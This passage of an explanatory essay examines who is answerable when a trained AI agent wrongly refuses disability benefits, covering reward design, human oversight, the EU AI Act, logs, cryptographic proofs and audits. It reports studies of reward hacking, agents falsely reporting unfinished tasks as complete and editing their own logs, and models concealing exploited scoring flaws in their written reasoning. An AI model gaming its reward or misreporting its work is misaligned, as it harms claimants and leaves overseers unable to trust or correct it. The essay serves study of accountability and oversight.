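Responsibility moves from the individual decision to the choice of objective when three conditions hold: nobody judged the individual case, the harm was part of a pattern that the objective rewarded, and the people who chose or kept the objective could have found this out and had a reasonable alternative. All three hold for the 900 silent claimants. It would be pointless to ask who got each file wrong, because nobody read the files and the agent did what its training had rewarded.

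The roofer's refusal could be an ordinary error or the result of a flawed objective. If manual workers appeal as often as other people, the reward discouraged wrongly refusing them, and his refusal was an ordinary error. The agent may have given his surgeon's letter too little weight. The supplier and the head would then answer for how they tested the agent and how many errors they accepted. But if manual workers seldom appeal, and the agent wrongly refuses them more often for that reason, the objective is at fault, even though the roofer himself appealed. An investigator could find out by retraining the agent on the same claims with the experts' verdicts as the reward. If the extra refusals of manual workers disappeared, the old reward had produced them.

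Training a system on results mainly changes who is to blame, since the agency still owes the roofer an explanation and his arrears. A caseworker who had his file open and time to read it, but confirmed a plainly wrong refusal, would also be to blame, whatever reward the supplier had used to train the system.

Sometimes the choice of training examples matters as much as the reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), eight models were trained on a reward they could exploit, and only two learned to exploit it. Researchers then took models that had not learned to exploit it, gave them some examples containing exploits, and trained them on the same reward. These models learned to exploit the reward within 100 training steps, and some eventually did so more than 96% of the time. If the supplier's past cases include years of officials refusing people who never complained, whoever selected those cases shares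 responsibility for what the agent learned from them.

People can also become responsible for an objective they did not choose if they keep it after they have reason to doubt it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a warning score, based on probing a model during training, that rises about 40 training steps before frequent hacking begins. Engineers who see the score rise can stop training and change the reward. The head will have no such score, but a charity might tell her that its clients with severe depression are losing their benefits and are too ill to appeal. If she replies that only 2% of refusals are overturned and leaves the agent running, she is to blame for the refusals that follow, even if she had a good excuse for the earlier ones.

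## When is it fair to hold a human overseer answerable?

When a charity complains about wrongful refusals, the head may reply that a caseworker reviews the agent's doubtful decisions. If one of those decisions is wrong, hers is the only name on the file. Whether it is fair to hold her answerable depends on how much control she had, and a person can take part in a decision without controlling it.

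### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments first called for "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built a definition on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. They point out that being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may lack the information or the options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions:

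- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system did to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds that this person must properly understand the system, both technically and morally.

One can test whether a system tracks reasons by changing a reason and seeing whether the decision changes. The agent that was rewarded for refusals that were not overturned would fail this test, because it refused people who seldom appeal, no matter how strong their entitlement was.

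It also matters whose reasons the system tracks, and which ones. If the head mainly wants to save money, an agent that refuses more people when the budget is tight tracks her wishes very well. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track the considerations that count for or against a decision, not whatever motivates the person in charge (reported in Baum, Kiener and colleagues, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that a system can respond to immediate reasons and miss more distant ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but not follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. There might be a good reason for each letter the benefits agent sends, but twelve of them could exhaust a sick claimant.

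The benefits office also does badly on the tracing condition. The engineer understands the reward but not disability law, the caseworker knows the law but not the agent, and the head knows a little of both. None of them meets the condition unless they learn enough of what the others know. Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision, and an office where the caseworker signs every letter could still fail both.

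### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

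- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in certain listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, names access to essential services as one of the listed fields, so the earlier date would probably apply to a benefits office. But if a public authority's system is already in use by then and its design does not change significantly, the authority and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

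Article 14 sets no minimum time per file and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. It requires two people to verify a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and it allows exceptions to that rule. For a benefits office, what the article requires depends almost entirely on what "effectively" means. Helping a caseworker remain aware of automation bias may be worthwhile, but awareness alone will not enable her to identify which refusals are wrong.

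### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

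*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to the benefits office. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food benefits. The 31 who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestions, and the researchers varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% correct scored 27 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. But wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that people working alone found easiest.

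The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those working alone got 22% right, and those whose chatbot was always correct got only 65%, although they would have scored 100% by copying its answers. These caseworkers advise clients and do not decide claims, but their results suggest that an overseer may add errors as well as remove the machine's.

Other groups behaved similarly. In an identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 1,592 members of the American public switched from their own answer to an AI's wrong one in 9% of trials, while cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

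*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice from an AI, and in 29 they corrected a mistake after seeing good advice. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled them, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have been misled more than 7% of the time when it was wrong.

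Overseers find discrimination even harder to notice, as it may be visible only across many cases. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A caseworker who reads one roofer's file has little chance of noticing that the agent disadvantages manual workers in general.

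### Two minutes for each file

Suppose the agency is clearing a backlog, and the caseworker receives 200 flagged files for an eight-hour day. Even without a break, she has 480 ÷ 200 = 2.4 minutes for each. If the model flags 90% of wrongful refusals and she corrects half of those, she corrects 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of all wrongful refusals. Out of 300 wrongful refusals, 30 never reach her, she corrects 135, and she confirms the other 135.

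If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, she can read 24 in a day, and the agency would need nine caseworkers to read all 200. Failing that, the head can sometimes catch more errors by sending her fewer files. A stricter threshold might flag only 60% of wrongful refusals but leave her enough time to correct 90% of those, which would stop 54% of the total.

It might seem that the 45% would fall if the model and the caseworker failed on the same cases. It need not, because a refusal gets corrected only if both of them succeed, and a file that both would have missed costs no more than a file that one of them missed. But some claimants may get almost no protection. Say that 120 of the 300 wrongly refused people are manual workers, and that neither the model nor the caseworker can see what a claimant's job involves:

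| | Wrongly refused | Flagged | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | 120 | 90 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Everyone else | 180 | 180 | 126 | 70% |
| Total | 300 | 270 | 135 | 45% |

The head would see the same 45% as before. Shared weaknesses also make extra checks less useful. A second caseworker who caught half of what the first one missed would raise the share stopped to 67.5%, but one who missed the same files would leave it at 45%.

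Someone should therefore also read a sample of the files that the model did not flag, such as the roofer's. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the American food benefits programme. When human reviewers saw just the cases an AI had flagged, only 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target, even assuming that the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. The study assumed its detection rates rather than measuring them, but better flagging would still not reveal a kind of error that the model cannot detect.

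Extra work, like lack of time, can discourage a caseworker from disagreeing with an AI tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool whose entry in a public register says that caseworkers have the final say. A member of a civil society organisation objected that the entry could not show the conditions caseworkers work in. They may be short of time, and they may have to write a report for quality assurance staff whenever they depart from the tool's recommendation.

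### Crumple zones and accountability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, lost control. The pilots received much of the criticism, although years of automation had left them with little practice for this situation.

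Dan Davies describes nearly the opposite failure in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In an *accountability sink*, a rule or process determines the decision, and nobody the affected person can reach has the power to change it. For example, an airline's gate staff may have to tell a passenger that she has lost her seat under a policy they did not write, and her complaints to them will never reach the people who wrote it.

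The roofer faces something like an accountability sink. His letter has no name on it, the staff who answer the telephone can only read the decision back to him, and the head refers questions to the supplier, which cites commercial confidentiality. His only recourse is the tribunal. A claimant whose file was flagged can complain about a named caseworker, but that caseworker had only 2.4 minutes to review the file. If the agency responded to criticism by printing the caseworker's name on every letter, it would mostly replace the accountability sink with a moral crumple zone, in which caseworkers take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

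It is fair to blame the caseworker for confirming a wrongful refusal if she had the evidence, the time to read it, and the authority to overturn the decision without risking her job. It is fair to ask for her reasons even if she had none of these, because from an answer like "I had two minutes and no description of his job" the tribunal would learn that it should question the head next. If the caseworker never told anyone that she could not read 200 files in a day, she may be partly answerable, although the head could also have worked out that this was too many.

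### Setting the rules beforehand

Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot oversee agents properly just by reacting to what they do. In their main example, an agent manages email for the leader of a research group, handling dozens of messages an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved each action, but she would notice problems late if she looked only at overall patterns. The agent declines each student's meeting request for a sensible reason, such as short notice. By the end of the week, it has turned away mostly students, which she would never have accepted.

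They propose adding *anticipatory oversight*, in which the person in charge decides beforehand what the agent should respect, then inspects what it did and revises her instructions. They call these instructions a normative agenda. At the benefits office, it might contain:

- Purposes: decide claims correctly and within eight weeks, with correctness first.
- Limits on authority: write to claimants and hospitals, but never to employers.
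- Values and other considerations: treat silence as no evidence against a claimant, and consider what the job demands of the body.
- Escalation conditions: pass a claim to the caseworker if the medical report is missing or two doctors disagree, and alert the head if refusals of any occupation rise sharply.

The caseworker would then see the files that the head had decided in advance needed human judgement. With 20 a day, she would have 24 minutes for each.

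Baum and colleagues see this as a way for an agent to track the distant reasons that nobody can identify from a single decision. They admit that no one can list all these reasons at the start. The head might realize only after reading a month of letters that she objects to sending a sick person twelve requests for papers, and she would then add a limit. For this to work, the system has to treat the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, not reduce it to a score. The head must be able to read the records, so they can't consist of a million justifications in a form no human could get through. Her revisions must also take effect promptly, because if every change requires retraining the agent, she will be inspecting decisions made under instructions she has already replaced.

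### Answering without being at fault

Under this proposal, the head owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything properly. Baum and colleagues take this idea from Kiener, who calls it *strict moral answerability*. The word "strict" comes from strict liability, but she owes only an explanation, not compensation or a penalty.

Shoemaker objects that a person can be answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that she may have had an earlier one, because taking precautions against a general type of harm is a way of responding to the reasons against it. Suppose the head had not thought to forbid letters to employers, and the agent revealed a claimant's diagnosis to an employer. She may not have foreseen this,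 but protecting medical information was part of her job and she could have taken precautions against leaks, so on Kiener's view she is answerable for the leak.

An overseer asked to answer for a harm can justify the agenda as adequate, or admit that it was deficient but offer an excuse, such as ignorance that was not her fault. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm or argue that preventing it was not part of her role. If none of these answers is true, she should acknowledge the failure and perhaps apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

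How much an agency head must answer for depends on how broadly we describe the type of harm. If the type is "anything bad that happens to a claimant", she must answer for nearly everything. That would be an absurd standard for blame, but it is tolerable when she owes only an explanation, which takes her an afternoon and may be the only way the claimant can find out what happened. But a minister who demands an explanation may also decide whether she keeps her job, and in Bovens's account the possibility of consequences is part of accountability. Strict answerability stays fair only if the agency does not punish people merely for having something to explain.

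### Four points of failure

Baum and colleagues use the stages of this process to identify what went wrong and who should answer for it. In this case, the head sets the agenda and the supplier provides the system that has to follow it.

| Failure | Example at the benefits office | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The head omits a consideration that her role requires, such as the physical demands of a job | The head |
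| Translation | The software turns "consider what the job demands" into a fixed number of points | The supplier |
| Compliance | The agent has a usable instruction to pass on claims without a medical report, but refuses them anyway | The supplier |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the refusals with the agenda | The head if she skipped it, the supplier if the records were unreadable |

More than one of these can contribute to the same harm. The head and the supplier may then each be fully answerable, because one party's duty to explain does not reduce the other's. The caseworker is not in the table, which seems right as long as she had no say in the agenda. If the agent escalates a claim to her and she has time to read it, she is answerable for her decision in the ordinary way.

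### Luck and the illusion of control

Moral luck remains a problem. Two heads could write identical agendas that don't cover employers, and only one of their agents might write to an employer. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme shifts luck without removing it, since a head is still lucky if her agenda happens to cover the cases that arise. They reply that her duty to explain does not depend on this luck, which affects only whether her explanation justifies her, excuses her or leaves her open to blame.

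But an unlucky head will worry about blame, and once the letter has reached the employer, the omission will look more obvious than it was. A tribunal could reduce this effect by comparing her agenda with agendas that careful agencies wrote around the same time. If none of them mentioned employers either, her excuse is much stronger.

A further objection is that an agency could create an illusion of control by producing agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions without changing a single decision. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't prevent this, but argue that it makes the pretence easier to detect, since a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection involves looking for patterns. But an agency head who is only pretending to exercise control does not want to detect the pretence, so detection depends on someone else who does.

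An outside inspector could test for tracking by adding an instruction to a copy of the system, for instance that chronic pain must count, and rerunning 100 old claims in which chronic pain was the main complaint. If every decision stayed the same, including refusals that the instruction should have reversed, the agenda would not be controlling the agent, even if the agency had documented that agenda well.

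Baum and colleagues' account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it can cover an institution. This is a serious gap for a benefits office, where a head may retire and leave her successor an agenda that a committee wrote. They also think current agents do not meet their requirements, citing, among other failures, Shapira and colleagues' finding that some agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk system that needs anticipatory oversight but cannot yet support it. An agency that agreed could still let the agent gather medical reports and sort the files, but people with time to read them would make the decisions.

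## Can explanations, records and audits show why a learned system did what it did?

The tribunal that hears the roofer's appeal depends on evidence from the benefits agency and its supplier, whoever decides the claims. It may ask what happened to his claim, whether the agency used the procedure it had approved, and why the agent refused him. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others. For example, a complete log of the agent's actions would not show why the agent gave his injury so little weight, and a convincing explanation might describe a different version of the agent from the one that handled his claim.

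### What happened to the claim?

An event log is a file in which software records its actions as it performs them. The log for the roofer's claim might give the agent's version, the time it opened each document, the doubt score, and the time the letter went out. Somebody has to choose these entries in advance, and if the supplier did not program the agent to record which documents it opened, the tribunal may never find out whether the agent opened the surgeon's letter.

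*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that a log is an ordinary file, so someone can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide a break-in. Organisations therefore restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to a separate machine.

An agent's own report of its work is weaker evidence than a protected log. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes reported unfinished tasks as complete, and they could edit their own daily logs.

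The tribunal needs to know who acted and what they did. An *agent identifier* is a label that ties an action to a particular agent, and ideally to the person or organisation behind it. A display name is not enough to establish who acted. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, two agents correctly concluded that an email was fraudulent, but both had relied on the chat account that the attacker claimed to have taken over. A digital signature is harder to imitate. The sender computes it from the message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key sent the message and that nobody has changed it since.

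### Assigning causes from the record

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signatures with a method for working out who caused a harm. The system is meant for groups of software agents, robots and human supervisors that give each other instructions. Every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it relies on, and a statement of its intended effect. At regular intervals, a recorder condenses the latest messages into a short code that also depends on the previous code, so anyone who later alters or removes a message will produce a mismatch.

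After a harm, Audita proceeds as follows:

1. It collects every verified message that leads to the harm through the lists of earlier messages.
2. It discards messages whose intended effect never came about.
3. It grades the remaining messages with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A required message that nobody sent can also count as a cause.
4. It reruns the events without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
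5. It checks whether the sender broke a duty that somebody had registered beforehand.

Audita finds a participant culpable only if it broke a duty and its conduct helped to cause the harm. For example, the benefits office might register a duty to open every medical report before deciding. If the agent opened the surgeon's letter only after refusing the roofer's claim, it broke that duty. Rerunning the case with the letter opened first would show whether the breach affected the decision.

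Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models that solved school mathematics problems together. A planner gave the problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen inserted faults and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best of the other methods and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In at least 95% of the failures, the aggregator shared responsibility with the solver that had made the mistake, because it had a duty that would have prevented the failure if carried out. A method that names a single culprit leaves out this shared responsibility, as it would leave out the second model's part in the roofer's refusal.

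In simulated factory incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents, Audita assigned responsibility correctly in every type of incident. It blamed nobody for 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, whereas language models that judged the same accidents always blamed someone, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". A tribunal should therefore be wary of asking a chatbot to decide from a log who was at fault.

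These tests favour Audita, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same concept of responsibility that Audita calculates. They also tried a reduced version on 184 logs from another research group. Nobody could rerun the logged events, and this version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. Much of Audita's advantage seems to depend on rerunning events, and exact reruns require the supplier to keep the old parameters and control every source of randomness.

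Without signatures on the record, forged entries led Audita to blame an innocent participant in all 450 trials. The forgeries had no effect when the record was signed. Signatures could not stop a dishonest insider from making an innocent agent a real cause of harm, and the insider succeeded in all 600 simulated attacks. But Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no duty.

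Audita cannot detect influence outside the record. If the head telephoned the supplier and asked for fewer grants, her call would not appear among the messages. The verdict also depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability reversed in about 70% of cases. An agency that writes its own list of duties could largely decide who will be found at fault.

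They also prove that if someone can follow every duty and still make an honest mistake, no set of duties checked against the record alone can both clear everyone who complied and catch every harmful error. This limit matters more for the roofer. The benefits agent may have opened every document in the right order, consulted the right guidance and still refused a man who was entitled to the money. An audit would find no breach, and the tribunal would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the error.

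### Did the agency use the procedure it had approved?

Even an accurate log may not show that the agency treated the roofer like everyone else. The agency could have used a harsher version of the agent on his claim, or changed the agent after seeing who had applied. Publishing the software does not rule this out, because nobody can tell from it whether it produced a particular decision. Kroll and colleagues mention American election officials who used an uncertified update of their voting software instead of the certified version. Publication may also be impossible when the inputs are medical files.

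Their solution uses a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. It is a short code computed from a file and a secret opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the code and, in practice, nobody can find a different file that fits it. At the benefits office, the method would have four steps:

1. Before any claims arrive, the agency publishes a dated commitment to the agent, including all its parameters.
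2. When the agent refuses the roofer, the agency publishes one commitment to his file and another to the decision.
3. The agency adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone check a statement without learning the secrets behind it. If f is the committed agent, x the committed file and y the committed decision, the proof shows that y = f(x).
4. If the roofer appeals, the tribunal can order the agency to hand over the agent, the file and the opening keys, and can check them against the published codes.

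The commitments alone would not be enough, because the agency could seal a meaningless file or refuse to open the envelope. The tribunal would then know the agency had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. The proof rules out a meaningless file, because the agency cannot produce a proof without an agent, a file and a decision that fit together.

If the agent decided at random, the agency could repeat the draw until the roofer lost. Kroll and colleagues studied this problem in the American visa lottery, whose applicants sometimes suspect favouritism. They propose computing each draw from a starting number that combines a value chosen by the applicant, a value the agency committed to earlier, and something that identifies the applicant, such as a social security number. The agency could then neither choose the result nor secretly draw again, and a court could repeat the calculation.

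Until recently, such proofs were impractical for large language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) called them prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Later that year, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. A request of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, so proofs for 100,000 claims of that length would cost about 6,400 dollars.

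Cost is no longer the main obstacle, but others remain. Solberg's proof applies to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, and its most likely next token differs from the original's about one time in seven. The agency would have to test and use that version. Each proof also reveals a little about the parameters, so a supplier's secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that hides the parameters and works with a model that has 400 billion of them. By default, each of its proofs covers a single token, which might be enough for "grant" or "refuse" but not for a letter. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a newer design keeps the parameters hidden however many proofs it produces.

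Bicakci proposes a method that takes less computation and relies on special hardware. The model runs in a protected part of a processor that the computer's operator cannot read or alter, and the processor signs a record of what ran. He designed it for research grants, so that an appeals board could check which model and scoring guide the agency had used. The record also identifies the original application and the cleaned-up text that the model received. If the benefits office kept such records, the tribunal could convert the roofer's file again and check whether the conversion had dropped the surgeon's letter. The tribunal would have to trust the processor's manufacturer, whereas Solberg's proof relies on cryptography alone.

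When the rule is written, a tribunal can use these methods to judge directly whether it is lawful. It opens the envelope, reads that the limit is income X, and decides whether the statute allows it. With the trained agent, the envelope contains billions of numbers. Kroll and colleagues warn that proving software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy, and there may be no specification of what a learned system has learned. The agent that refused people who seldom appeal would pass every check, and each of those people would receive a valid proof that the agency had used the same procedure for them as for everyone else.

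### Why did the agent refuse him?

Cranefield and Oren note that "account" has two meanings. A financial account sets out information according to fixed standards, while a narrative account explains or excuses what someone did. Logs and cryptographic proofs resemble financial accounts. The reasons in the agent's letter are more like a narrative account, and they may persuade the tribunal even if they had nothing to do with the refusal.

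A tribunal can test an explanation by changing a fact and rerunning the claim. With a severity weight of 0.32, for example, a higher severity rating raises the roofer's chance of a grant. If the tribunal changes his occupation to translator and his chance stays the same, the agent ignored his job, and any statement in the letter that the agent considered the demands of his work was false.

Explanation software automates this idea. It makes many small changes to a case, records how the output responds, and fits a simple formula that ranks the facts by importance. This ranking can be misleading. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones such software generates, and two popular explanation tools failed to reveal the discrimination. The tribunal would do better to rerun real claims with one fact changed, although Kroll and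 colleagues note that this kind of testing reveals little about untried inputs and may not show why the outputs differ.

A model whose results look fair may still use different reasons for different people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) examined credit decisions in four datasets. Established methods for making error rates more equal between groups did not make the explanations for the decisions more consistent, and some of the methods made them less consistent. This finding depends on how well the explanations capture the models' workings, but it still gives the tribunal a reason to rerun the roofer's claim, even if manual workers lose their appeals as often as other people.

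### Can the agent's written reasoning be trusted?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a tribunal cannot assume that this text always shows what produced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer that seemed to come from unauthorised access to a computer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

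The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. The models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

With rates like these, an admission is worth much more than silence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something improper, such as the layout of a hospital's forms, decided a claim. Suppose also that the agent's reasoning mentions the layout in a quarter of the cases where it was decisive, and never otherwise. If the reasoning does not mention it, the chance that the layout was decisive falls only to:

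(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

An agency that offers the tribunal twenty pages of sensible reasoning has therefore shown very little about what influenced the agent.

In work published in December 2025, OpenAI tried to get a model to admit faults more often. It asked a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate confession stating whether it had obeyed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, so that admitting a fault would not lower the answer's score. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

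That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it concealed 22% of its faults, but if it misbehaved in only 8%, it concealed more than half. Confessions are also more likely to reveal some faults than others. An agent that skipped a medical report might admit it, but one that had learned to give too little weight to manual work might report, with no apparent dishonesty, that it had followed every instruction.

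Researchers from several AI companies have also warned that written reasoning may become less informative as models change.

### What can an audit add?

To learn how often the agent repeats the mistake it made on the roofer's claim, somebody has to examine many claims, because rerunning one cannot show this. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, sets out an influential procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before the company releases a system. The auditors define the system's purpose and possible harms, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and then decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Auditors following this procedure at the supplier might have asked early on which claimants the agent was likely to fail, and tested it on claims from different occupations.

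Internal auditors can see the training data and talk to the engineers, but they work for the company that wants to sell the product. Outside auditors may be more independent but see less. Kroll and colleagues consider testing only a system's inputs and outputs the weakest way to examine software. They mention Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. A supplier could similarly give the auditor a better agent than the one it sells. A commitment lets the tribunal check that the agent that passed the audit is also the one that refused the roofer.

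The auditor must also choose the claims. Suppose she has experts decide past claims again until she has 500 valid ones from manual workers and 500 from other people. If the agent wrongly refuses 12% of the first group and 2% of the second, she should find about 60 wrongful refusals among the manual workers and 10 among the others, a difference far too large to be chance. If the supplier chooses the claims, it can leave out most of the 60 that were wrongly refused.

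Cryptographic methods can make this kind of cheating harder even when the auditor is not allowed to see the files. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a test on 32,768 real American mortgage applications. A number that the bank does not control determines the sample, and the bank proves the gap in approval rates between groups without revealing the applications. The proven gap was within 0.0029 of the true one, and each of the 32 proofs took less than four seconds. An agency could prove the gap between manual workers and other claimants in the same way. But a gap in approval rates does not show who was entitled to the benefit, so experts would still have to decide a sample of claims.

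If the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems may not get the next contract. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Measuring smoke is easier than judging disability claims, but a regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, and have a second team of experts decide some of the claims again.

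Legislators have begun to consider how to oversee AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require them to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. A register helps people complain about a bad auditor, but auditors still face pressure from the suppliers who pay them.

### What the tribunal could establish

For the roofer's appeal, the tribunal could use each source as follows:

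| Source | What the tribunal could establish | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Protected event log | The agent opened the surgeon's letter, and nobody read the refusal before it went out | Whether the agent gave the letter enough weight |
| Audita's analysis of the log | Whether a breach of a registered duty changed the result | Why an agent that broke no duty reached the wrong decision |
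| Commitments and proofs | The approved version of the agent refused him and decided everyone else's claims | Whether that version applies the law correctly |
| Rerun with one fact changed | His occupation made no difference to the decision | How training produced an agent that ignores it |
| The agent's reasoning or confession | Which reasons the agency must defend, and any admission to follow up | Whether those reasons produced the refusal |
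| Independent audit | The agent wrongly refuses 12% of valid claims from manual workers and 2% of others | Whether his own claim is valid |

The tribunal can decide whether he is entitled to the benefit without any of these sources, by reading the surgeon's letter, asking what a roofer has to lift and climb, and applying the legal test. It needs them to find out whether the agency should reopen anyone else's claim. If his occupation made no difference in the rerun, but the audit of the same version found six times the error rate among manual workers, the tribunal would have good grounds to tell the agency to review its refusals of their claims, even if nobody could identify the parameters responsible.

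## Who has to answer under current law?

The tribunal can award the roofer his benefit and arrears without finding anyone at fault. If he lost his flat because he fell behind on rent while he waited, he would normally have to sue separately for that loss. Courts are often reluctant to allow such claims against the state. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to let people sue officials for damages after the government had wrongly stopped their disability benefits, partly because Congress had already given them a way to appeal. The roofer could sue the supplier instead, but he has no contract with it.

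He therefore needs a legal rule that makes the agency or the supplier liable to him. Judges and legislatures developed the main rules he could use to deal with careless people, faulty goods, employees and criminals, and a learned system does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

### Negligence

A person is negligent if she owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and so causes a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution when:

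cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose one more caseworker would cost the agency 60,000 euros a year and halve its 300 wrongful refusals, each costing a claimant 2,000 euros. She would prevent losses of 150 × 2,000 = 300,000 euros, so by this test the agency was careless not to hire her.

Even if the roofer proves this, in most courts he must also show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the refusal of his claim. If he can show only that the extra caseworker would have caught half of the errors, the probability is exactly 50%, which is not enough. All 300 claimants could lose for this reason, although carelessness caused 150 of the refusals. The roofer needs evidence about his own file, for example that any caseworker who read the surgeon's letter would have paid him.

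Courts also have no settled standard of care for learned systems. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, which discusses UK supplier contracts, suggests that good practice might include testing for invented facts, starting with tightly restricted agents, recording incidents and telling users about known limitations. An agent can still make mistakes even if its supplier takes all these steps.

### Defective products

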